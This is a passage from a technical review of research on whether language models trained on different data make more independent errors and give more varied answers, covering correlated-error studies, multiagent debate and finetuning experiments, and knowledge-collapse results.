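Their comparison of early and late layers is more relevant to mixed teams. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from a layer's activity whether the model would answer correctly, and divided each network at the layer where the probe first did better than chance. Average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, and the drop exceeded 0.40 in 89 of 91 pairs. They interpret this to mean that the models represent the problem similarly but then reason about it differently. However, they measured the activity at the last word of the problem, before the models had written any reasoning. Two models could also prepare the same answer through very different activity, so low similarity in the late layers doesn't guarantee different answers.

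Models with similar representations can still give different answers. CKA was slightly higher when two models gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same one (0.906). It was also higher on problems that most models failed (0.897) than on problems that most solved (0.830), except in mathematics, where the order reversed. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways. They advise choosing models for a team by how their outputs differ rather than by how their representations differ.

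### Shared errors

Two accurate models will often agree because both are right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore counted how often two models chose the same wrong option, using only questions that both got wrong. They used the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

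When two models both answered a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random errors would match a third of the time, since each question has three wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have nine wrong options, the average was 42.3%, against 12.7% for random errors. The 60% figure covers only the 71 models on HELM, though Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer on the risks of using many similar models, applies it to the whole set of over 350.

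Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each feature of a pair of models adds to this agreement. The last row of the table is the sum of their estimates for how much each model's accuracy adds.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | not available |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

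Choosing models from different companies therefore reduces agreement only slightly, and on HELM, choosing accurate models increases it by much more. Models from different companies may also be related. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

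Less independent models can still be the better choice. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which firms used language models to rank applicants. Firms did best when they used recent models from five companies, which were more accurate but more correlated than models picked at random. The simulation matched applicants to jobs and involved no voting, but choosing models for a team also involves a trade-off between accuracy and independence.

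Models can agree on wrong answers without being alike in any deep way, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If one option attracts 70% of wrong answers and two others attract 15% each, two models that err independently will choose the same option 53.5% of the time when both are wrong. Accurate models may agree more often on wrong answers because the questions they still miss are the most misleading, or because the answer key is wrong and the models are right. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that accurate models may prefer wrong answers that are closer to the truth. The reason errors coincide makes no difference to a majority vote, but it matters for the proposal to vary the training data, because new data may not help with a question that misleads nearly every competent reader.

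*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measures how many errors pairs of models share, after allowing for wrong answers that attract many models. Tieman and Markou had 38 models, including GPT-5.6, answer each question in ten benchmarks five times. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how strongly each question draws models to the same wrong answer, then combined this with the pair's own error rates to calculate an expected level of shared error. Their score is 0 when a pair shares no more errors than expected and 1 when it shares as many as possible. Averages across groups of pairs were mostly between 0.09 and 0.17, so models still shared more errors than expected, though questions that are hard for every model may explain part of the excess.

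They also tested whether one can predict shared errors from how differently two models write. They collected the models' answers to 100 open-ended requests and measured the difference between them in two ways. One was difference in meaning, taken from embeddings. The other was compression distance, which depends on how much two texts help a program to compress each other. If *C* is the compressed length of a text, the distance between texts *x* and *y* is

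(*C*(*xy*) − the smaller of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)) / the larger of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)

If two texts compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 700 bytes together, the distance between them is (700 − 400) / 500 = 0.6. Two identical texts would score close to 0, because the second copy adds almost nothing to the compressed size. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of the distance that came from character frequencies alone.

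Difference in meaning barely predicted shared errors. The shared-error score was 0.141 for the pairs closest in meaning and 0.139 for those furthest apart. When pairs were ranked by compression distance instead, the score fell from 0.167 for the closest to 0.086 for the furthest. With ability and difference in meaning held constant, the rank correlation between compression distance and shared errors was modest, at −0.216, but it was negative on all ten benchmarks. So a team whose answers seem varied in content may make errors that are no more independent than those of a team whose answers seem alike. However, the study compared pairs and did not test whether teams chosen by compression distance answer more questions correctly.

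How similar two models' errors are may depend more on the models' abilities than on which companies made them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compares models that judge which of two responses is better. On one benchmark, the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight model (one whose weights are free to download) was 0.07. By the formula for effective team size, five judges with a correlation of 0.42 are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones. Adding open-weight judges would make the errors more independent, but those judges were less accurate on this benchmark. The experiment doesn't show why the leading models make similar errors.

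Newer models may be growing more alike. According to *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), excess agreement was 0.056 between two models from 2024 and 0.178 between two from 2026. But most of the 2024 models were open and none was a frontier model, while most of the 2026 models were closed. The rise may therefore reflect the kind of model rather than its date. Agreement with human readers also rose by a similar factor, which would be expected if the models had simply become better at the task.

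*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and contrasts it with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The human range comes from other research, which used different questions. Events that almost nobody expected can also produce a high correlation between otherwise dissimilar forecasters, because such events make almost everyone wrong in the same direction.

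Averages over pairs of models can also hide how often a whole team fails together. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) identified 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models got wrong. On some of these, all the models chose the same wrong option, while on others their choices were about as scattered as random ones. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all 15 leading models in its pool were wrong on 16 of 480 questions, far more than their average pairwise correlation predicts. The gap remained when the pool included only one model from each company, though its exact size is uncertain because there were so few joint failures. No vote or choice among the models' first answers could have been right on those 16 questions.

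Models can also be confident in the errors they share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examines difficult science questions that GPT-4.1 and Claude models both got wrong. When they picked the same wrong option, both tended to repeat it across runs, so a system that gives confident agents more weight would reinforce these mistakes. The sample is small, and one comparison uses only 12 questions and is not statistically significant.

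Models that often make the same mistakes can still succeed on different questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The paper attributes the vote's poor result to correlated errors, though the weaker models' votes may have contributed.

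At least one model nearly always gave a right answer, which looks like a good opportunity for deliberation. But this is easy to achieve on a multiple-choice test. If every question had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

### Open-ended answers

Multiple-choice questions can show whether models share mistakes, but not whether they come up with the same ideas. To study this, Jiang and colleagues built Infinity-Chat, a collection of about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot. They gave each model 100 of these requests, 50 times each, with word choice set to be fairly random. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.

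The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Models from different companies and countries could still score high. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with a model from Alibaba's Qwen family and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models gave an identical motto when asked for one about success and wealth.

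Schaeffer and colleagues' harder comparison, which uses pairs that answer the same request with different ideas, gives a baseline for these scores. Such pairs typically have a similarity between 0.70 and 0.72. The least similar models in the original study averaged 0.71, about what we would expect if their answers usually expressed different ideas. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of models and requests. Still, a similarity of 0.71 is no evidence that two models' answers express the same ideas, while 0.82 is more suggestive.

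Jiang and colleagues also pooled 25 models' answers to each request and took the 50 that were most alike. These came from about eight models on average, which they take as a sign that the models are hard to tell apart. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the count would be 1 if each model's answers formed a separate group, and about 22 if the answers' similarity did not depend on which model wrote them. Eight is closer to separate groups than to complete mixing. Nobody has established what the count would be for 25 diverse writers.

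Labelling the ideas in responses gives stronger evidence of likeness than comparing their embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model record what each metaphor about time compared it to. Of the responses from 43 of the original study's models, 90.2% used a river, and 3.3% used the weaver, which Jiang and colleagues had described as a second cluster. In the newer set of 15 models from three companies, 85.1% of the responses that offered a single metaphor used a river. Three of those responses drawn at random would all use a river about 62% of the time, and ten would all do so about 20% of the time. A small team would therefore often start with only one metaphor to discuss, while a larger sample would usually include another. Time was an unfavourable topic for finding variety, because by most measures of how close answers are, it was among the least varied of the 12 topics tested.

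Many people might also choose a river, a comparison that goes back at least to Heraclitus. Determining whether the models are less varied than people requires human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect such answers but suspected that a language model had written most of them. They conclude that the published evidence does not establish a hivemind, but leave open whether one exists.

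Changing the prompt was easier than using different models, and it also changed the answers. Asking the model to write a metaphor as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid what other models would say, reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4.0, but the increase was not statistically significant, and more answers could not be classified. A test of mixed teams on open-ended tasks should therefore include a single model with a better prompt for comparison.

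It is unclear whether mixing models itself adds variety. Under the plain prompt, one model's answers spread over the equivalent of 17.4 independent directions in the embedding space, while the pooled answers of all 15 models spread over 43.7. But the pool contained 750 answers per topic, and each model had written only 50 of them. A fair comparison would draw 750 answers from a single model.

### The missing variable

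None of these studies separates the effect of training data from the effects of other differences between finished models. Kim and colleagues estimate the effects of company, architecture and accuracy, but not of training data. Models from the same company usually share data as well as methods. Models with the same architecture may be versions of one base model, and so share most of their training text. The effect of accuracy is also hard to interpret, because developers may reach high accuracy by collecting much the same material or by adopting similar tuning methods.

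The internal comparisons have the same weakness. Tests on untrained networks show that architecture can produce a high CKA without any training data, but they don't show how much of the likeness between trained models comes from their data. Cárdenas Piepereit chose four models to separate the effects of architecture and developer as far as possible. Models with the same type of architecture were more alike by CKA than models with different types, regardless of who had made them, but the results for shared neighbours were inconclusive. The cause of the repetition that Jiang and colleagues found in open-ended answers is also unsettled.

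The likeness of current models is therefore a reason to doubt that a team of well-known models will be very diverse, but it's weak evidence that training models on deliberately different data wouldn't help. Separating the data could make models far more independent than any pair measured here if most of the likeness comes from overlap between developers' training text, but would change little if it comes from architecture, tuning or the questions themselves.

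## Experiments that give each model its own training data

No published study appears to have pre-trained several models on separate bodies of text and then had them deliberate, which would be the most direct test of the proposal. Researchers have instead fine-tuned copies of one model on different data, paired public models trained on different mixes of languages, and divided a text among small models that do not communicate.

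### Agents that train on their own answers

In *Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam and colleagues, 2025), the agents start as identical copies of one model, and each then trains on different data from their own debates. The method addresses a weakness of self-improvement, in which a model trains on answers that it or its copies wrote. The final answers of a debate are accurate but often similar in style and method, so repeated training on them gives a model little variety.

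Subramaniam and colleagues therefore train several models in two roles. Generators write the first answers, and critics revise them. Each cycle of training has six steps:

1. Each generator answers a training problem by itself.
2. Each critic reads a summary of the other agents' answers and writes a revised answer.
3. A majority vote over the revised answers decides which answer counts as correct. The method uses no answer key.
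4. Each generator trains on those of its own first answers that match the vote.
5. Each critic trains on exchanges in which a first answer that didn't match the vote changed to one that did, together with exchanges in which the answer matched throughout.
6. The newly trained models debate again, which produces the data for the next cycle.

Suppose the three generators answer a problem with 12, 12 and 15, and all three critics settle on 12. The first two generators then train on their own solutions, which may have reached 12 through different reasoning. The third generator gets no training data from this problem, but the third critic trains on the change from 15 to 12. Over hundreds of problems, each model builds up its own training set, and these sets differ only because of random word choice.

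The main experiment used three agents, two rounds of debate and 500 training problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The table shows the percentage of test problems that two small models, Microsoft's Phi-3 and a Mistral model, answered correctly.

| Model | Untrained, one answer | Debate after one cycle | Debate after five cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 45.6 | 58.8 | 66.0 |
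| Mistral | 16.6 | 22.5 | 28.2 |

The improvement over the untrained model overstates the effect of training, because the first column gives the accuracy of single answers and the others give the accuracy of a debate followed by a vote. The gains between the first and fifth cycles, 7.2 points for Phi-3 and 5.7 for Mistral, are a fairer measure. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so both gains are a little more than twice the standard error of the difference. When a single model was trained on the debates' results instead, its accuracy peaked after one cycle.

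Mistral improved even though many of the voted answers must have been wrong, since it solved only one problem in six before training. The filter in step 4 may explain this. If the three generators make three different mistakes, at most one of their answers can match the vote, whereas a problem that all three solve correctly gives each of them a training example. Correct solutions can therefore make up a larger share of the training data than of the original answers.

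To find out whether the agents stayed different, Subramaniam and colleagues measured the variety of their responses in two ways, one based on the distance between the responses' embeddings and the other on how probable a language model finds the responses. Over the cycles, variety held steady on one measure and rose on the other, while a single trained model lost variety on both. They also tried less compute-intensive ways of keeping a single trained model varied, by raising its sampling temperature or giving each copy a different identification number in its prompt, but neither did as well as separate training.

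The researchers then removed parts of the method one at a time. Accuracy fell when the agents read each other's full responses instead of a summary, when the team had no trained critics, and when copies of one trained model replaced the separately trained ones. The last comparison is the closest to a test of separate data, because the agents still debate but no longer differ in training. But the full team has six trained models rather than one, so it also received more training in total. The researchers also did not test how well the separately trained generators would do by voting without discussion, so the gain could come from better and more varied first answers alone.

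The method protects variety only in how the agents reach the agreed answer, because the vote removes every minority answer from the generators' training data. The embedding measure also compares only the final responses that match the vote. It could detect that one agent used algebra and another drew a diagram, but not that an agent had stopped proposing an unpopular answer.

This matters most when the majority is wrong. If the correct answer in the example above was 15, two generators train on a mistake, the third loses a correct solution from its training data, and the third critic trains on a case in which a right answer changed to a wrong one. Training can then strengthen a mistake that a vote could not correct. On MATH, the benefit evidently outweighed this danger. For an open-ended request, though, a majority answer is only a common one, and a team that trained on its own votes would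 learn to give that answer more often.

### Models tuned on different subjects

Experimenters can also choose how the models' training data differ. Feng, Panaganti and colleagues (2026), in *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems*, fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, each on a different domain of Tulu-v3, a public collection of instruction-tuning data. They then had the three models debate, repeating the exchange three times. The model that had done best on a separate set of questions wrote the final answer by summarising the last responses. Although the models shared everything the base model had learned, the experiment combined different training data with real deliberation.

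The table compares the three models' average result when working alone with their result in debate. The last column shows a single model made by merging the three models' parameters, which combines the same training data without any discussion. All figures are percentages. The selected results include large gains and large losses.

| Task | Average model alone | Debate | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
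| MATH, competition mathematics | 77.4 | 81.3 | 71.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, varied reasoning problems | 38.5 | 45.9 | 40.9 |
| TheoremQA, problems that require a theorem | 27.9 | 30.3 | 25.0 |
| GSM8K, school word problems | 82.4 | 76.5 | 83.9 |
| MMLU-redux, academic subjects | 65.6 | 55.5 | 69.9 |
| TableMWP, word problems about tables | 61.9 | 42.5 | 60.8 |
| BLEnD, everyday knowledge of different cultures | 72.2 | 67.1 | 73.0 |

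Debate scored above the three models' average on 5 of 14 tasks and below it on 9. Beating the average is a weak test, because a user could choose the best of the three models. On MATH, the models' scores were so close that even the best must have been below 79%, so the debate beat all three. On BIG-Bench Hard, the scores were far enough apart that the best model could have matched the debate.

The results partly agree with the theory that discussion helps agents that can check one another's claims. Debate helped on three reasoning tasks and hurt on MMLU-redux and BLEnD, which depend more on knowing facts. But it also hurt on GSM8K and TableMWP, where agents should be able to check the arithmetic, possibly because the system returned one model's summary instead of taking a vote and so could lose a correct answer after the discussion. The experiment didn't include a vote among the same three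 models or a debate among three copies of the base model, so it can't show whether tuning the models on separate domains contributed to the gains on MATH.

After the debates, Feng, Panaganti and colleagues trained each model on the team's outputs, had the retrained models collaborate again, and repeated this for up to three cycles. This almost eliminated the advantage of debate on MATH, where the models averaged 82.0% alone and 82.1% together. On TheoremQA the advantage grew, with the models averaging 33.6% alone and 39.1% together. Training on a team's answers therefore sometimes gives each model the benefit of the team, which leaves less reason to run the models together.

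Such training could also make the members alike, since they all learn from the same outputs. The researchers feared this, so they tried a version in which only a third of each model's training examples came from the team. Another third came from the strongest single model, and the rest were the model's own answers, included to preserve its specialisation. This version did 4.67% better on average than training on team outputs alone. The improvement may have come from the model's own answers, or from the strongest model's examples, which were included partly because they might be easier to learn from.

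Specialised models also improved by 19.6% over the cycles with the methods that both teams could use, compared with 10.0% for a team of general-purpose models from different families. Feng, Panaganti and colleagues attribute this to the specialists' complementary strengths. The specialists also had more room to improve on some tasks, such as TableMWP, where their first debates scored 42.5%, compared with 68.0% for the general-purpose team.

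In a further comparison on three datasets, this method beat three earlier ones, including that of Subramaniam and colleagues, by 7.7% on average. Keeping each agent's training data separate may therefore not be the most effective way to raise a team's accuracy, even if it keeps the agents' reasoning more varied. Feng, Panaganti and colleagues did not count how many different solutions their teams produced.

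### Models that learned from different languages and communities

Culture is a natural subject for the proposal, because a model trained mostly on English text may not know what counts as good manners in Korea or Iran. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) paired seven public models in all 21 combinations. Two were trained mainly on English, one on English and Korean, and two on English and Chinese. The other two covered many languages. All had seven to nine billion parameters.

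Each pair read about 2,600 short stories set in 75 countries and judged whether the characters' behaviour followed local etiquette, broke it, or did neither. The two models answered separately, gave feedback on each other's answers, and then answered again. If they still disagreed, a larger model with 27 billion parameters read the debate and decided. The table shows percentages for five of the pairs and the average over all pairs. "Either right" is the pair's coverage when the two models worked alone.

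| Pair | Languages | Each model alone | Either right | After debate and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 and Gemma-2 | Both mainly English | 63.7 and 68.9 | 82.6 | 79.7 |
| Gemma-2 and Aya-23 | Mainly English; 23 languages | 68.9 and 65.8 | 82.6 | 79.7 |
| EXAONE-3 and Aya-23 | English and Korean; 23 languages | 63.5 and 65.8 | 91.6 | 77.5 |
| Yi-1.5 and InternLM-2.5 | Both English and Chinese | 70.7 and 67.8 | 75.7 | 73.9 |
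| InternLM-2.5 and Aya-23 | English and Chinese; 23 languages | 67.8 and 65.8 | 70.8 | 74.1 |
| Average of all 21 pairs | | 66.4 and 67.5 | 81.9 | 76.3 |

In nearly every pair, debate with a judge scored higher than either model alone. But the judge alone scored 79.2%, more than the average pair scored with the judge's help. The judge can't be the only reason for the improvement, because the two models' own final answers also became more accurate, averaging 69.1% and 74.2%.

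Part of that improvement comes from answering twice. When each model reviewed its own answer without a partner, the seven models' average accuracy rose from 66.9% to 68.9%. After debate, the average was 71.7%, so reading another model's answer and feedback added about three points beyond self-review. Ki and colleagues did not run debates between two copies of the same model, which might have produced the same gain.

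The models' training languages did not predict the results well. Llama-3 and Gemma-2, both trained mainly on English, tied for the best score in the standard debates. InternLM-2.5 and Aya-23 were trained on quite different sets of languages, yet they had the lowest coverage of correct answers of any pair. EXAONE-3 and Aya-23 had the highest coverage, above the 87.5% expected if their errors were independent, so they tended to be wrong on different stories. Because there were only three possible labels, this may mean that the two models tend to choose different labels, not that they learned different customs. The pair's final accuracy was also 14 points below its coverage, so it did not make full use of the correct answers it had.

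Another reason for caution is that every prompt in these debates included the rule of etiquette that applied to the story. The rule helped a lot, since the seven models scored only 42.8% to 51.0% without it. But the models then mostly had to apply a custom stated in the prompt, rather than recall one from their training data. A model trained on Korean text had little chance to contribute information that its partner lacked. Leaving out the rules would make the experiment a better test of the proposal.

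Ki and colleagues report that both models were right on 29.5% of stories before discussion and 63.7% after it, a rise of about 34 points. Measured from the answers the models gave when working alone, the rise is about 12 points. Those answers were right 66.4% and 67.5% of the time, and at least one was right on 81.9% of stories, so both were right on 52.0%. Two models with those accuracies must both be right on at least 33.9% of stories, so their first answers in the debates must have been less accurate, perhaps because the prompts differed.

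By the same arithmetic, at least one of the two models was right on 69.1 + 74.2 − 63.7 = 79.6% of stories after debate, slightly less than the 81.9% for models working alone. On average, then, discussion helped by bringing both models to answers that one of them could already have given, rather than by widening the range of stories the pair could judge correctly.

The researchers also hoped that debate would make accuracy more equal across cultures. They divided the accuracy for each cultural group by the accuracy for English-speaking countries, so a ratio of 1 means equal accuracy. The average ratio was 0.960 for single models, 0.969 when models reviewed their own answers, and 0.972 after debate, so models achieved most of this small improvement without a partner.

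*Modular Pluralism* (2024) describes a different design, in which a large general-purpose model works with smaller models, each trained on text from a community with a particular culture or political or social perspective. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025), which uses this system for comparison, explains the system's three modes. The large model can summarise several smaller models' responses, choose one smaller model and build on its response, or combine the probabilities that the smaller models assign to each possible next word.

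The helpers do not read or criticise one another's responses, so this isn't deliberation. But a summary can present several views in one reply, whereas a debate that ends in a vote has to discard all but one. If the aim is to avoid a single conventional answer, training on separate data may be more useful when the system ends with a summary. For this to work, the large model must report the unusual views faithfully, and someone must collect enough text from each community, which *Modular Pluralism* notes could be difficult on a large scale.

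### One text divided among many models

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, control the training data more strictly than any of the debate experiments. They ask whether it is better to train one model on all the available text or to divide the text among several. They are concerned with model collapse, the deterioration of models trained repeatedly on model-written text. Rare facts and phrasings are unlikely to appear in what a model writes, so each generation of training can lose some of them.

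The main experiment uses small models called OPT-125m and GPT-2, with about 125 million parameters each, and around 800,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. In separate runs, Hodel and West divide this text at random among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a pre-trained model. With 16 copies, each one gets only about 50,000 tokens. The runs then proceed as follows:

1. Each model trains on its own share of the real text.
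2. Each model reads passages from its share and writes a continuation of each one.
3. A program pools and shuffles all the continuations, and divides them equally among the models.
4. Each model trains on its new share.

The last three steps repeat until the models have gone through ten rounds of training. The total amount of text stays the same however many models there are.

After every round, the researchers measure perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts real text that it has not trained on. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th token that actually came next, and there are *n* tokens, perplexity is

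exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better prediction. For runs with several models, Hodel and West average the models' perplexities, then average over the rounds to compare whole runs.

The single model was best after the first round, when all the models had trained on real text and differed only in how much they had received. Voting theory predicts this disadvantage of dividing the data. Once training on generated text began, the single model deteriorated quickly. The group of 16 started poorly but improved over time. When results were averaged over rounds, one model was best for up to three rounds with OPT-125m and two with GPT-2, while four models were best over all ten. When the researchers extended the OPT-125m runs to 20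 rounds, the best number of models continued to rise.

They repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions:

- *Larger models.* With a version of OPT that has 350 million parameters, the best number over ten rounds rose from 4 to 16, mainly because single models and pairs collapsed more severely.
- *Some real text.* Replacing 10% of the generated text with original Wikipedia text in each round helped the single model most and narrowed the gaps, but hardly changed which number of models was best.
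- *More random writing.* A sampling temperature of 1 slightly helped the single model, and a temperature of 2 did serious harm to the larger groups. Neither removed the advantage of having several models.
- *Different families.* One OPT model and one GPT-2 model did better together than two models of the same family.

Hodel and West give two explanations for the advantage of dividing the data. The first, which doesn't depend on variety, is that once generated text is bad enough to make a model worse, a model that trains on less of it is damaged less. The second is that a model learns little from text resembling what it would have written itself, while a model trained on other articles can supply something new. In further tests, the amount of data alone could not account for the results, and adding more models that were similar to one another did not prevent collapse. These tests favour the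 second explanation, although they don't measure how much each one contributes.

The experiment measures diversity by counting models. It applies the formula for the effective number of ideas to the models' shares of the ecosystem, and since the shares are equal, 16 models always give a diversity of 16. But all 16 start from the same pre-trained model and train on random samples of the same encyclopedia, so they may differ very little. After the first round, they also all draw on the same pool of generated text. Models trained on law, fiction and chemistry might differ far more, but an experiment that divides its data at random can't test the effect of such differences.

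The models also never deliberate, since no model reads another's answer to a question before giving its own. They affect one another only through later training. The results are more relevant to systems that keep retraining on their own discussions, as in experiments by Subramaniam and colleagues and by Feng, Panaganti and colleagues, than to a fixed team that debates a question once. The comparison with those systems is still loose, because they select answers before training on them, while Hodel and West pool everything their models write.

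Perplexity also doesn't measure the breadth of solutions. A model could predict Wikipedia well and still compare time to a river whenever someone asks for a metaphor about time. The average of the models' separate scores doesn't measure what they could produce together, either. The study's closest measure of breadth is an indirect one, the spread of perplexity across passages and models, which Hodel and West interpret as a sign of how varied the represented information is. Groups that divided the data among more models had a wider spread, but the spread narrowed between the first and last rounds in every group.

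### The comparison a direct test needs

A direct test of the proposal could borrow its main control from Hodel and West. Each model in one group would pre-train on a different kind of text, such as law, fiction or science. Each model in a second group, with the same design, would pre-train on a random share of the same texts combined. All models would train on the same amount of text, so any difference between the groups would come from how the material was divided. Without the second group, a gain that seemed to come from separate subjects might come only from having several separately trained models.

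The test would also need a team of copies of one model trained on all the text. Comparing the other teams with this one would show whether the variety gained by dividing the text is worth the knowledge that each model loses. All three teams would answer once by voting and once after discussion, and the researchers would count distinct solutions on open-ended tasks. Small models would make the experiment affordable, though Hodel and West found that the best way to divide the data changed when model size increased less than threefold.

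## Mixed teams compared with single-model teams on questions with one right answer

Most experiments on mixed teams use released models from different families and treat the family as a stand-in for the training data, although families differ in other ways too. Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023) make the usual argument in *ReConcile*, that copies of one model share biases and gaps in knowledge which models from other families may be able to correct. But they acknowledge that they don't fully know what data the commercial models they used were trained on, or how large those models are. A mixed team may therefore do well because its members learned different things, or only because one member is better than the rest.

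### What a mixed team has to beat

Suppose model A answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and model B answers 60 of those 80 correctly and no others. Suppose also that each model always gives the same answer to a given question, so its copies always agree. Three copies of B score 60 in a majority vote. Replacing two of them with copies of A raises the score to 80, because A then has the majority.

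The mixed team scored 80, which is 20 points more than the team of Bs and above its members' average of 73.3. But B contributed nothing to that score, because every correct answer came from A. Three copies of A would also have scored 80.

Suppose model C replaces B. C also answers 60 questions correctly, but 15 of them are among the 20 that A misses. A vote among two As and a C still scores 80, because the As outvote C whenever they disagree. If discussion with C led the As to correct their answers to those 15 questions without changing any right answers to wrong ones, the team would score 95. Only a score above 80 would show that the team had used C's correct answers to questions A misses.

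A mixed team is worth assembling only if it beats its best member, not just its average one. Copies of one model can also gain from debate, so the mixed team should also be compared with a team of copies of its best member. Chen and colleagues report scores for both comparisons on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 75.6% alone, a debate among three copies of it scored 83.7%, and a mixed team that included it scored 87.7%. The mixed team beat GPT-4 alone by 12.1 percentage points, but beat the debating copies by only 4.0.

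The stricter comparison, between a team and its best member, can hide a benefit of variety. Wynn and Satija found that discussion can turn right answers into wrong ones, so a team might do worse than its best member even when the others know things that the best member doesn't.

### The early gains

In the first of these experiments, a small trial, Du and colleagues had ChatGPT debate Google's Bard on 20 problems from GSM8K. Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone solved 14, and the two together solved 17. On one problem both models began with wrong answers, and ChatGPT used Bard's faulty response to reach the right one. The gain over ChatGPT alone is too small to mean much. Even if the debate lost none of the problems that ChatGPT had solved, three changes would all be improvements by chance one time in eight. The trial also didn't include a debate between copies of ChatGPT on the same 20 problems.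 On a larger sample from GSM8K, such a debate scored 85%, the same as the mixed team's 17 out of 20.

Chen and colleagues tested the idea more fully with ChatGPT, Bard and Anthropic's Claude 2. Their method, ReConcile, adds several things to the standard protocol:

1. Each model answers the question, explains its answer and states its confidence as a number between 0 and 1.
2. A program groups the models' responses by answer and shows them to every model, along with the stated confidence.
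3. The prompt also contains a few solved questions with explanations written by people. The researchers chose explanations that had made one of the other models correct a mistake, as examples of what might convince it.
4. Each model revises its answer, explanation and confidence. The discussion stops when all three agree, or after three rounds.
5. The team's answer is the one with the most confidence behind it, after a correction for the models' tendency to misjudge their own certainty.

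In the last step, one model can outvote two. If one model gives an answer with a corrected confidence of 0.8, and two others give a different answer with 0.3 each, the first answer wins by 0.8 to 0.6.

The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly. Claude 2 was the best of the three models on every task.

| Task | Claude 2 alone | Best single-model debate | Mixed team |
|---|---|---|---|
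| StrategyQA | 73.7 | 71.3 (Claude 2) | 79.0 |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | 66.7 | 68.3 (Claude 2) | 74.7 |
| GSM8K, school word problems | 79.3 | 83.0 (ChatGPT) | 85.3 |
| AQuA, algebra word problems | 60.3 | 65.3 (ChatGPT) | 66.0 |
| Date understanding | 78.7 | 75.3 (Claude 2) | 86.7 |

The mixed team passed the stricter test on all five tasks, though by less than a point on AQuA. But the single-model debates used the ordinary protocol, without confidence weights or human explanations, so these gaps don't measure the effect of mixing alone. In a fairer comparison, three copies of ChatGPT used the whole ReConcile method and scored 72.2% on StrategyQA, 6.8 points below the mixed team. Copies of Claude 2 would have been harder to beat, but Claude 2 was less than three points better than ChatGPT in the matching test, so its greater ability probably explains only part of the difference.

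Chen and colleagues also reported the StrategyQA scores round by round. Before any discussion, the mixed team's weighted vote scored 74.3%, hardly better than Claude 2 alone. After two rounds it scored 79.0%, so nearly all of the benefit of mixing appeared once the models had read one another's answers. However, the human explanations seem to have been essential. Without them, the mixed team ended at 74.5%, about the same as before the discussion. The mixed team did very well on the date task, which had no such explanations, so discussion or voting among different models can evidently help without them on some tasks.

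These results come from 100 questions per task. At that sample size, a score of 79% has a standard error of about four points from the choice of questions alone. Chen and colleagues report error margins of one or two points, but these come from repeating the test on the same questions. They found similar trends, however, on the full sets for StrategyQA and date understanding. Their voting control came within two points of the mixed team on CommonsenseQA, even though it drew its answers from ChatGPT instead of the stronger Claude 2.

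Chen and colleagues also checked whether the mixed team's first responses were more varied, which many other experiments don't do. Using embeddings to measure similarity, they found that paraphrases of one ChatGPT response scored 0.940, three separate ChatGPT responses scored 0.910, and responses from the three different models scored 0.874. Some of that difference could be stylistic. The different models also agreed less often at the start than copies of one model did, but by the third round they agreed on every question, whereas ordinary single-model debates left 13% of questions unsettled after four rounds.

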